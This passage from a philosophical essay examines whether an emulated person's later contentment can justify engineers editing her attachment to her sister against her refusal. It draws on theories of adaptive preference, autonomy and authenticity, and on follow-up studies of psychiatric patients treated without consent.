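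One repair is to require approval both before and after the edit. Edit B would then fail because Ana refused it, and Edit A might pass if she wanted it. But Pettigrew thinks even approval at both times is not enough. Suppose someone values the prospect of being a parent highly, and that of staying childless almost as highly. After adopting, this person would get little from life, but would still think it slightly better than life without the child. So the person wants to adopt beforehand, is glad afterwards, and would have regretted not adopting. Adopting therefore also passes Howard's test. Yet staying childless would surely be better, because the person would have a good life apart from a slight regret.

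An edit could have the same effect. It might leave Ana so low that hardly anything pleased her, while making her old life seem even worse. She could then sincerely say that she was glad of the edit and would choose it again. We would learn that she preferred her new life to her old one, but not how well either was going.

### Weighing the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew proposes that a person's present self should decide on behalf of her past, present and future selves, as a chief executive decides for a corporation. To evaluate an option, the present self takes the value that each self in the resulting life would put on that life, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results.

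Here is how this might work for Edit B, with invented numbers and without Ana's past selves.

| | Value she puts on life with Edit B | Value she puts on life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 40 | 70 |
| Ana later, if edited | 80 | 50 |
| Ana later, if unedited | 40 | 70 |

If Ana gives her present self a weight of ¾ and her later self ¼, the edit scores (¾ × 40) + (¼ × 80) = 50. Going without it scores (¾ × 70) + (¼ × 70) = 70, so she should refuse. She should accept only if her present self's weight is less than ¼.

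The calculation leaves out the 50 in the table, which is the value the edited Ana puts on the life she did not have. When she says she would choose the edit again, she is comparing that 50 with the 80 she gives her own life. Pettigrew argues that this is the wrong comparison. On his view, we should compare how much the edited Ana values the edited life with how much the unedited Ana values the unedited one, and also count Ana's present values.

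He illustrates the point with two menus. On the sorbet menu, the diner first takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the ice cream menu, the diner first takes a pill that makes them hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. Someone who picks the sorbet menu will wish they had ice cream, while someone who picks the ice cream menu will be glad not to have the sorbet. The sorbet menu is still obviously better, because that diner eats something delicious.

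Pettigrew therefore goes further than Harman. He thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is mistaken reasoning even when someone is choosing between going for a run and watching a film. To justify the run, they would also have to know how much they want to go now and how much they would have valued the film after watching it.

The scheme requires putting the values of different selves on one scale. We can compare the edited Ana's 80 with the unedited Ana's 70 only if both use numbers in the same way, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has raised this difficulty and has also objected that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as though they were other people. Pettigrew has tried to construct a common scale, but whether any such method succeeds is still an open question.

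A further difficulty is that the future self can outweigh the present one if it is enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew accepts this for the reluctant parent. If the parent's later love is great enough, the weighted total favours adopting, and he concludes that the government's nudge would be legitimate after all. But this would let the engineers overcome any refusal by installing enough enthusiasm. If Edit C left Ana so pleased with her new life that she valued it at 200, then with the same weights as before, the edit would score (¾ × 40) + (¼ × 200) = 80, more than the 70 for refusing.

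Pettigrew allows Ana to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to her, and none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. After Edit C, Ana's values are not abhorrent, and since she keeps her old memories and work, she may not seem very alien either. In setting the weights, Pettigrew considers what the selves have sacrificed for each other, how closely their minds are connected and how many values they share. He does not consider whether somebody installed the future self's values, although in his later essay on consent he treats it as crucial how a preference was formed.

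## Whether the origin of a preference matters

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares that they are too green. Jon Elster built a theory on this change of mind in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet if a fair distribution is one that gives people what they want, nobody harms him by doing so, since he no longer wants them.

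Elster calls preferences adaptive when people adjust them to what they can get without being aware of it, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knows what is out of reach and deliberately reshapes her aims to fit. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. According to Elster, planners usually learn to value what they can have, while people with adaptive preferences devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to.

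Edit B is not quite a case of sour grapes. Ana's attachment did not fade because her sister was out of reach. The fox seems to end up with a false belief about the grapes, whereas Ana still knows exactly what her sister is like and misses her less. But the engineers would be making the mistake Elster describes if they cited her contentment in their defence. They reduced both her closeness to her sister and her wish for it, and she is content partly because she wishes for it less.

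Elster's point also helps with the question of whether satisfying an installed preference can make a life go better. It seems that satisfying the preference is good for the edited Ana once she has it, but that this was no reason to give it to her. To say that it never does her any good would be hard on her, because it implies that she gains nothing from the quiet evenings she now wants. But getting those evenings doesn't show that she is better off than she would have been if she still looked forward to the calls.

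### Influences that have to stay hidden

It is hard to say exactly how the fox differs from the runner. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's book and rejects them all. Elster describes adaptation as purely causal, but planning has causes too. He describes it as unconscious, but most people's desire for dinner also forms unconsciously. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planners are guided by preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been brought up to want to be an obedient wife. Because of this desire, she unknowingly suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. By Elster's formula she is planning her character, but it looks more as if her upbringing is still controlling her.

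Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of an ice cream advertisement during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, the explanation has to change. Each of them will either find her own reasons for wanting ice cream or start to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them.

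The engineers could keep Edit B secret and let Ana put her cooler feelings down to growing older. They could also show her the record of what they changed, and she would miss her sister no more than she did before she read it. Edit B therefore passes Colburn's test if the engineers are open about it. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so he isn't committed to approving of the edit. Still, Ana's case suggests that secrecy is not the main problem. Unlike the fox, who has to fool himself, Ana is affected by the edit whether or not she knows about it.

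### Judging a preference by its content

Other philosophers pay more attention to what a person has come to prefer. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men, had no prospect of promotion and seemed to accept this. Nussbaum doubts that such acceptance shows all is well, because she starts from a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, including good health, bodily safety and attachments to other people. Begon (2018), reviewing Elizabeth Barnes's *The Minority Body*, explains that Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen count a preference as adaptive if limited options have shifted it towards something worse.

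Serene Khader defended a more detailed version in 2011. She focuses on preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up if they had better conditions and a chance to think them over. She does not assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. For example, a woman who lets her husband eat first may have made a shrewd bargain in a household where she has little power.

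Nussbaum and Khader would find little to object to in Ana's new preference after Edit B. She can still love people, and plenty of people ring their sisters less often than she does now. Nussbaum and Khader would have much stronger grounds if the edit had left her unable to care about anyone. Her new level of attachment is ordinary, so any objection to it has to concern how she came by it.

Pettigrew discusses such preferences in his 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA. In his example, a seriously ill patient agrees to a risky operation because novels, school lessons and her parents have taught her that only productive lives have value. There is nothing wrong with caring mostly about productivity in one's own life, but Pettigrew thinks her consent is not completely effective because an unjust society gave her no other way of thinking about her situation.

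He contrasts her with a woman Iris Murdoch called M, who at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified. M keeps thinking about the younger woman and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. An engineer could have made M fond of her daughter-in-law overnight, but M would not have noticed anything new about her, much as Ana came to miss her sister less without learning anything about her.

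### Barnes on dismissing contentment

Doubting someone's contentment because of where it came from can be unfair to them. Barnes argues this about disabled people in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that disability is part of the reason. Others often reply that disabled people have merely adapted to a misfortune, as patients adapt to illness. Barnes argues that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it can be bad for a person in some respects and good in others, and can make a particular life worse, but being disabled does not in general mean being worse off.

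Barnes relies partly on what disabled people report, so she has to answer the charge that their preferences are adaptive. According to Begon, Barnes thinks Elster's standard is too demanding because few people's preferences would meet it. She thinks Nussbaum and Sen's standard applies only if disability is worse than the alternative, which is what the disabled people she relies on deny. Having limited options doesn't set disabled people apart, because everyone's body limits their options. Men can't give birth, and a gay man can't have a biological child with his partner, but people don't usually dismiss their contentment on those grounds.

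Barnes's opponents therefore need an independent reason to think that disability is bad. If they assume it and use the assumption to discredit everyone who says otherwise, no testimony could correct them. Barnes considers this an injustice to the people they refuse to believe. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) quotes her pointing out that in the 1950s most people thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

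Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences which other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A person gains nothing by pining all her life for a career that was never open to her. Bruckner would distinguish good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test is sensible for someone who has given up on being a concert pianist, because she can look at her new ambitions and find them petty. It doesn't help with Edit C, which tampered with Ana's ability to find fault with what the engineers did to her.

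The edited Ana might raise Barnes's complaint. She could say that her colleagues trusted her about her own life until the day of the edit. She could add that they know people who are only moderately close to their sisters, and believe those people when they say they are happy.

She would have a point. If her colleagues assume her life must be worse, and treat her denials as proof of how deeply the edit went, they are reasoning like the people Barnes criticises. They would also be wrong to doubt what she says about her tiredness or her work, because Edit B left her able to judge both. If many emulations had been edited, employers could find it convenient to dismiss every complaint about working conditions as a result of the editing.

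However, Ana's colleagues have a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on a low opinion of her life. They know what the engineers changed. A painter who loses her sight in an accident may gradually come to care about other things, but the accident didn't directly weaken her love of painting, and she can say how much she misses it. Edit B weakened the feeling that would have made Ana aware of what she had lost. This is independent evidence of the kind Barnes asks for, though it shows only that Ana is a poor judge of that loss, not that her life is worse overall. The evidence has to come from the record of the edit, because Ana could make the same complaint, in the same words, after Edit A or Edit C.

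Even if Ana's complaint succeeded completely, it wouldn't help the engineers. Barnes argues that it can be wrong to cause a disability even if disabled people are no worse off. Causing one may be an unjustified interference with another person, and becoming disabled can be very hard on a person even if being disabled is not. The father in Howard's story was likewise wrong to break his son's legs, however good a life the old clown had. So Ana could persuade everyone that her present life is as good as her old one, and they could still think that nobody had the right to change it.

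Begon finds Barnes persuasive in many respects but thinks she pays too little attention to the opposite mistake of never questioning the preferences of oppressed people. Those who don't recognise their own mistreatment may then get no redress because "no one complains". In a separate article, Begon suggests that calling a preference adaptive can mean either that it is irrational and a bad guide to the person's interests, or only that it is a bad guide to what others owe her. A wheelchair user who is happy to stay at home may be rational, and the town may still owe her a ramp at the library. Similarly, the edited Ana could be right about how her days are going even though her contentment is a poor guide to what the engineers owe her.

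### When a desire is a person's own

Philosophers of autonomy have a parallel dispute over what makes a desire someone's own. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wishes he were free of his craving, while a willing addict is glad of his and would renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought the willing addict acts on a desire that is his own, because he identifies with it. He later added that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, so even a person whose whole character came from a manipulator could be responsible for what he went on to do.

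On Frankfurt's view, Ana's weaker attachment is her own after Edit B if she thinks about it and is content to have it. It is also her own after Edit C, even though that edit produced the contentment too. Many people will find that hard to believe, but the view has some plausibility. A man who learns that he loves sailing only because of a lie his uncle told him does not usually stop loving it, and it would be strange to tell him that the love isn't really his.

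Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for Frankfurt as well as Elster. She identifies with her wish to be obedient, yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more her own. Gerald Dworkin, who held a view like Frankfurt's, therefore required that a person's reflection be independent of influences such as hypnosis and manipulation. According to Colburn, Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of which influences to exclude.

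*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a further difficulty that arises when preferences change. If a person has to endorse a desire only while she has it, an addict may count as autonomous during a craving. If she has to have endorsed it earlier, a devoted parent who never wanted children before having them does not count as autonomous. Ana rejected the weaker attachment before the edit and endorses it now, so whether she counts as autonomous depends on when she has to endorse it.

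John Christman proposed in 1991 that the answer depends on the desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to roughly the following:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
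- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Edits B and C fail the first condition if we ask how Ana would have responded at the time, because she had thought about such changes and refused them. But this version of the test seems too strict. A boy might spend years resisting any fondness for his stepfather, out of loyalty to his father, and finally give in. His affection would fail the first condition, although it is surely his own.

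Christman later changed the test, asking instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. The stepson passes easily. Edit B is harder to judge because when Ana reads the record of her edit, she has to react to the loss with what is left of the attachment. She might feel a pang and conclude that the engineers put something foreign into her, or she might not mind.

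After Edit C, she would almost certainly pass the test, because the test relies on her ability to object to the change and the edit has largely removed that ability. If the engineers had suppressed her objections more thoroughly, she would pass even more clearly.

As a safeguard, Christman requires the reflection to be free of distorting factors, and Edit C presumably introduces one. But to be sure, we need to know what undistorted reflection would be like for Ana. If the standard is how she reflected before the edit, both edits fail, but then her earlier self can veto any later change of heart, as the stepson's could. If the standard is how people ordinarily reflect, Edit C fails, because people don't ordinarily approve of everything others do to them. Edit B passes, because many people reflect normally without being especially attached to a sister. The safeguard therefore rules out Edit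 C by either standard, but whether it rules out Edit B depends on which standard we choose.

### Values implanted overnight

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), nobody asks the altered person about the change. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values overnight, without her knowledge, and remove the values that competed with them. Beth wakes up eager to get to her desk, and on reflection she completely endorses her new priorities.

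Ann and Beth now have the same desires and identify with them in the same way, so Frankfurt has no grounds for treating them differently. Mele thinks Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because Ann developed hers using her ability to assess and revise what she cares about, while the brainwashers bypassed that ability in Beth. Mele's test depends on what the brainwashers did and not on Beth's opinion of it, so her values would still fail the test if they had made her more enthusiastic.

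Mele also considers whether the person could get rid of the new values. Beth can't, at least for a while. Ana may be in a better position after Edit B, since she could ring her sister more often and see whether the old closeness came back. If she passed up many chances to do this over ten years, it would be harder to say that the distance was still the engineers' doing. It wouldn't be entirely her own doing either, because the edit gave her less reason to try.

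| | Attachment after Edit B | Attachment after Edit C |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own |
| Christman's original test | Not her own | Not her own |
| Christman's later test | Depends on the standard for undistorted reflection | Her own, unless the edit counts as a distortion |
| Mele | Not her own, at least at first | Not her own |

Ana received all her values at once, from a scan, which raises a possible problem for historical tests like Mele's. If a value could be her own only after she had developed it herself, no emulation would have any values of its own when it first ran. Mele can avoid this result because he requires only that nobody bypassed the person's capacities in the wrong way. The engineers did not override an existing emulation's judgement when they first started Ana, but they did when they made Edit B.

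I find Frankfurt's view more plausible as a guide to how people should treat Beth now. Her colleagues should let her get on with her work and shouldn't send her back to the brainwashers without asking her. Mele's view is more plausible as a response to the dean when he cites Beth's enthusiasm as evidence that he did nothing wrong.

### Enhancement that makes people approve of it

The published case closest to Ana's is in Varelius (2019), *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*. Kelly, an art director, uses new neuroscientific methods to become more creative, mentally sharper and more cheerful. She expects to stay the same otherwise. Afterwards she sees the world differently and wants to do things she had not expected to want, and she is pleased with her new personality. Her husband Larry thinks she is pleased only because the procedure changed her.

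The philosopher Karsten Witt had made a similar objection about a patient whose treatment altered his personality and also made him approve of the change. Witt wrote that in a sense "the approval is not his own", because it came from the intervention and not from independent deliberation.

Varelius replies with a story about Larry's own past. A few years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and began sleeping eight hours a night. He became more creative, sharper and more cheerful, and his personality changed in ways he hadn't foreseen. He accepted his new self because the new habits had changed his brain, not because of reasoning. Yet most people would regard his approval as autonomous. He knows what he was like before and after, he understands what changed him, and nobody else was controlling him. Varelius argues that the same is true of Kelly. Larry's change was slower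 and took more effort, but its effects on his brain were no less direct.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* defends the opposite view about interventions that aim to change people's moral attitudes. It argues that these interventions bypass reasoning and so leave the person a "passive recipient" even if she consented, whereas therapy and education usually demand effort and involvement. Larry did make an effort, but he put it into running and eating vegetables, not into deciding what kind of person to become. So it is hard to see why his effort should make his approval autonomous and why a lack of effort should count against Kelly's approval.

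Varelius's argument therefore seems sound for people who choose to change and then turn out differently from what they expected. If Ana had asked for better concentration, had never mentioned her sister, and had received Edit B by accident, she would be in Kelly's position. But Varelius defines autonomy as requiring freedom from controlling interference by others, and his conclusion about Kelly applies only if nobody unduly influenced her decision. Ana's actual case seems to fall outside these limits, because the engineers made Edit B after she had refused it.

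In a note, Varelius asks why the new Kelly's autonomy should depend on whether the old Kelly would have approved of her. It probably shouldn't, since most adults can run their own lives even though their teenage selves would be disappointed in them. The edited Ana may likewise be fully capable of running her own life, but that doesn't show that the engineers were free to ignore what she told them before the edit.

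Witt gave the earlier self a more definite role. As Varelius reports, Witt thinks a patient's approval amounts to informed consent only if he assesses his old life from his old perspective and his new life from his new one, and gives the two assessments equal weight. He must also count the change in his identity as heavily as his old self would have wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana rated her life at 70 before Edit B and rates it at 80 now, but her old self would have subtracted 30 for the weakening of her bond with her sister. The loss of 30 outweighs the gain of 10, so her approval would not count as consent.

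Witt's method has the advantage that the edit can't make what it took away count for less, because the earlier Ana rates that loss. But the edited Ana still rates her own new life, so engineers who made her delighted with everything could raise that rating from 80 to 110. Pettigrew's weighted total has the same weakness.

### Changing traits that seem central

Someone might object to Edit B because the edited Ana is no longer authentic, or true to herself. Bublitz and Merkel (2009), in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, examined how different theories of autonomy would judge six cases of enhancement. They concluded that theories of autonomy should not require people to be authentic, and that new methods of enhancement don't pose any unique danger to autonomy. The second conclusion seems right about Edit B. Without editing Ana, an employer could spend a year lying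 to her about her sister, which might weaken their bond just as much and would also wrong her.

Theories of authenticity also differ in whether they judge a change by its content or by the process behind it. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* compares theories on this point and notes that a personality change alone does not make someone inauthentic under any theory it considers. Anyone who says that Edit B made Ana inauthentic therefore has to say more than that it changed her personality.

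DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, explains why such changes can seem worse than they are. People use "identity" to mean both being literally the same individual and a person's picture of herself, including her values and the people she feels close to. An enhancement that ended one individual's life and replaced her with another would be terrible, but one that changes someone's picture of herself leaves the same individual alive, and she will still remember her life before it.

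DeGrazia then asks whether some traits are so central that nobody should alter them. He considers traits including personality, memory and the need for sleep, and for most of them he finds no good reason to think so. One of his characters, Darian, is an academic who wants a better memory and less need for sleep, much like someone who wants Edit A. Another, Chris, has had years of psychotherapy and hopes a drug will make him more outgoing and less inclined to second-guess other people's motives. Like Edit B, the drug could change how he feels about the people around him.

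On DeGrazia's view, it may be acceptable to weaken Ana's love for her sister even though it is central to her. If she had asked the engineers to do so, perhaps because grief over a quarrel was making her life unbearable, DeGrazia would probably not have objected. But he defends changes to which the person autonomously consents, and Chris wants to change, so DeGrazia's argument gives no reason to override Ana's refusal.

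Suppose instead that a fault in the computer's memory had altered the same connections by the same amount as Edit B, and Ana later said she was glad. Her gladness would be just as weak as evidence that she had lost little, because the fault would have weakened the same feeling. But no one would have overridden her refusal, so she would have no one to forgive. We would need to know who made the change and whether she had agreed to it to decide whether anyone had wronged her, but how far to believe her would depend on what the change did to her ability to notice the loss.

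## What patients treated without consent say afterwards

Psychiatric hospitals have long detained and medicated people who refused treatment. The treatment can change how a patient thinks, and some patients later say that the doctors were right to treat them. Researchers have interviewed thousands of patients treated this way, and their answers are probably the best large body of evidence on how people later view an intervention that they refused and that may have altered their judgement. The main difference from Ana's case is that many of these patients were too ill to decide for themselves when they refused.

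### Stone's "thank you" theory

In the 1970s many American states let doctors commit a patient to hospital only if they judged him dangerous. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, thought this was a bad test. According to Peele's (1976) review of Stone's 1975 book, *Mental Health and Law*, Stone doubted whether psychiatrists could predict danger and feared that hospitals would end up releasing the people they could treat and holding the ones they couldn't. He proposed asking instead whether a patient, once rational again, would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

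Taken literally, this requires doctors to predict whether a particular patient will be grateful. But Stone also gave a more exact test that doesn't mention gratitude, which Robitscher quotes in another review. The test is whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for the results the treatment usually has. Stone also required a serious illness that doctors could diagnose reliably, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution.

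On this version, the patient's thanks are a sign that the doctors met the conditions, but they don't replace any of them. A hospital that locked people up and did nothing useful for them would fail Stone's test even if they all left grateful. Edit B would fail too, because Ana was competent when she refused it. Still, if the theory is right, most patients should approve once they recover, and researchers have tried to find out whether they do.

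### What the follow-up studies found

A patient who approves of her forced admission may mean that she needed to be in hospital, that she is glad she went, or that it was right to force her. She can believe one of these without believing the others. For example, she might agree that she needed to be in hospital but think that a doctor who took more time could have persuaded her to go.

For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after they went home. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Of 198 who had said they did need it, only 9 later said they hadn't. Committed patients were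 less likely to come to believe they had needed hospital, and 61 per cent of the committed patients who had denied it at admission still denied it.

On average, the patients still reported about as much pressure and as little fairness as they had at admission, and they were no happier about how they had come to be in hospital. Gardner and colleagues conclude that "thank you" may be a misleading name, since they found little sign of gratitude among coerced patients, even those who decided they had needed treatment.

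These unchanged answers also suggest that treatment didn't just cheer the patients up so much that they looked back on everything more kindly. If it had, they should also have remembered the staff as fairer and less forceful, and their new belief that they had needed hospital would tell us little. Engineers could check Ana similarly by asking her about old decisions that had nothing to do with the edit. If she now approved of all of them, something would have made her easier to please. The check would miss Edit C, though, if the only thing that edit made her approve of was the edit itself.

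In the largest of these studies, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries, about half of those eligible. They asked a broader question, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to ...", and patients answered on a scale from 0 to 10. If any answer above 5 counts as approval, 55 per cent of the 1,809 patients interviewed after a month approved, as did 63 per cent of the 1,613 interviewed after three months. Opinions were often extreme. At three months, 24 per cent of patients gave the admission a 10 and 13 per cent gave it a 0.

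The share of patients who approved at three months ranged from 46 per cent in one country's sample to 86 per cent in another's, and differences in age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms didn't explain the gap. Priebe and colleagues suggest that differences in laws, clinical practice or national habits in answering such questions might. If clinical practice is part of the explanation, then how many patients approve depends on how hospitals treat them, as well as on whether they were ill enough to need treatment.

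The wording of the question is somewhat ambiguous, because a patient could find it right that she was in hospital but wrong that anyone forced her. Katsakou and colleagues interviewed some patients who held roughly this view. These patients thought they had needed acute treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. Others thought the admission was simply wrong, and some experienced it as a lasting threat to their independence.

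Approval also varies with the kind of force used. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on 1,353 European patients interviewed after three months. Of those whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others. This fairly small difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but staff may have been more likely to forcibly medicate patients who would have disapproved anyway.

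The English results don't fit very well with the idea that approval keeps growing as the memory of the ward fades. In 20 English hospitals outside their main sample, Priebe and colleagues report that 45 per cent of patients approved after one month and 50 per cent after three. When researchers followed up patients from 22 English hospitals after a year, only 40 per cent thought their involuntary admission had been justified. In a smaller group elsewhere, 72 per cent at first said their admission had been necessary, but only 60 per cent still said so a year after discharge.

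The one-year English figure comes from a minority of the patients. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to an interview at the start, and researchers interviewed 396 of those again. About 158 of the 396 approved. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if everyone missing disapproved, to 85 per cent, if they all approved. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the study can't establish whether most of the patients approved.

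| Where and when | What researchers asked about | Who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, a few weeks after discharge | Whether the patient had needed hospital | 52 per cent of those who had denied it at admission |
| Priebe and colleagues, three months after admission | Whether it was right that the patient was admitted | 63 per cent |
| 22 English hospitals, one year after admission | Whether the involuntary admission was justified | 40 per cent |

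More recent work has mostly used open-ended interviews. Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, gathered 291 such studies and found at least one negative experience in 279 of them and at least one positive experience in 167. These numbers count studies, so they can't show what share of patients approved. Nyttingnes and colleagues also compared interviews about involuntary admission held during the stay with interviews held later. Negative experiences were just as common in the later interviews, and positive experiences were only slightly more common. A marked difference would have given Stone's theory tentative support. The later interviews did contain more mixed opinions, so perhaps patients' views become more complicated with time.

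Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that if a reasonable number of patients came to approve of their treatment, this might show that doctors had been right not to put too much weight on refusals like theirs. He did not think that the later approval cancelled the earlier refusal. It seems most sensible to use the figures as he does, as evidence about a policy of treating people in a certain condition. On the European figures, more than a third of the people treated under that policy did not come to approve of it.

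### Restoring a judge or making a new one

A patient in an acute psychosis may refuse medication because she believes that the nurses are poisoning her. If the medication works, she can judge it by the standards she had before she fell ill. A specialist quoted in *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, a series of interviews with Swedish psychiatrists, said that compulsory treatment was sometimes about restoring the patient's autonomy. When it does that, the patient's later approval is better evidence that the treatment was acceptable, because the treatment didn't supply the standards she judges it by.

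Few studies have checked whether patients had recovered in this sense before asking for their opinion. In one that did, researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London assessed 200 newly admitted patients and found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. The researchers saw 94 of the 115 again at discharge or after about a month. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of those (83 per cent) said that others had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 who still lacked capacity but could answer the question, 20 (41 per cent) said the same.

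Of the 84 patients who answered, 42 per cent had recovered their capacity, including 59 per cent of those who approved and 17 per cent of those who didn't. Approval was therefore about twice as common among patients who had recovered their capacity as among those who hadn't. This gives the patients' answers some value as evidence, because they seem to have depended partly on whether treatment had worked.

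But part of this connection may come from the capacity test. To appreciate how the information applies to her, a patient usually has to accept that something is wrong and that treatment might help. A patient who still thinks she was never ill could fail the test for that reason, and would also be likely to say the doctors were wrong. The researchers assessed capacity before they asked for opinions, so a patient's complaints about her treatment were less likely to influence their assessment, but the same belief could still affect both results. The group was also small, and some patients may have hoped that agreeing would get them home sooner.

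Of the 35 patients who regained capacity, 21 had been in hospital under legal compulsion. Seventeen of the 21 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them, but 4 of the 20 who answered a separate question wished that doctors had not made some of their decisions. When asked whether doctors should be able to decide for some people with mental health problems, 15 said yes, 5 said yes with qualifications, and 1 said no. Of all the surveys' questions, this one is probably the closest to whether force can be right. The support is strong, but it is for a general power and not necessarily for how anyone used it.

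Unlike these patients, Ana could have passed the capacity test on the morning of Edit B, and the engineers then altered one of the things she would have used to judge the edit. A repair would be more like psychiatric treatment. Suppose a fault in the computer convinced Ana that an impostor had replaced her sister, and she refused to let anyone fix the fault because she thought the impostor had sent them. If they fixed it anyway, she would again judge by her old standards, and any thanks she gave them would deserve roughly the weight we give to the 29 patients' thanks.

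She might even have asked for such a repair beforehand. Some people with bipolar disorder want to do something similar with a self-binding directive, which tells doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that 463 of 565 people with the condition in a British survey endorsed the idea. Most of them gave their distorted thinking when unwell as the reason. But of the 65 who rejected it, 26 said that their thinking during an episode could be valid. So even people who have been through the illness disagree to some extent about whether they judge better when well or unwell. Where a directive exists, doctors have instructions the patient gave when she was well and don't have to rely on her thanks afterwards.

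### When there is no earlier judge to bring back

It is less clear that treatment restores someone who fell ill young. A girl who develops anorexia at thirteen and recovers at nineteen doesn't return to the standards of a healthy adult, because she never had them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a 2026 review, notes that many young patients are later grateful for coercive treatment, particularly if they have good relationships with their families and doctors. The girl's gratitude would be like a grown child's gratitude for her upbringing.

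Her later approval can still be evidence. She can remember being unable to think about anything except food, and compare that with having friends and an appetite. Doctors can also measure her weight and heart rate without relying on her approval. So later approval can be good evidence even when treatment did not restore an earlier self who could judge it, as long as the person can still see what she lost through treatment and there are other signs that it helped. Ana's approval of Edit B does not meet the first condition, because she can no longer see what she lost through the edit.

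Adults who have had eating disorders for many years often give a less grateful account. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, a 2026 interview study, found that patients generally had a negative view of hospital treatment, whether voluntary or forced. Looking back, many still said they had needed it, especially to get them to eat, though they were not glad of how it was done.

Other patients still disagree with their doctors when they leave hospital. In *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia as they were leaving. None thought their whole involuntary admission had been necessary. They said they had been angry, stressed or even perfectly well, and did not think they had been psychotic. Some felt better, but credited good conversations with staff and other patients.

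A psychiatrist could say that these nine had not recovered enough to recognise their illness. That may well be true of some of them, but doctors who said it of every patient who disagreed with them would be making the mistake Barnes complains of, because no patient's testimony could ever correct them. Doctors need a way to tell whether a patient has recovered that doesn't depend on whether she agrees with them.

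### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a propane explosion in East Texas severely burned Donald Cowart, who later took the name Dax. Winslade's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* recalls that doctors in Dallas and Galveston disregarded his pleas to stop the extremely painful treatment, on the grounds that he was incompetent. According to NYU's notes on a film about the case, he kept asking to go home and die, so the hospital called in a psychiatrist, Robert White, to assess him. White found that he could make his own decisions, but the treatment mostly continued. White's interview with him became the centre of the 1974 documentary *Please Let Me Die*, in which Cowart, though heavily medicated, argues calmly that the choice should be his. Winslade thinks Cowart was clearly competent.

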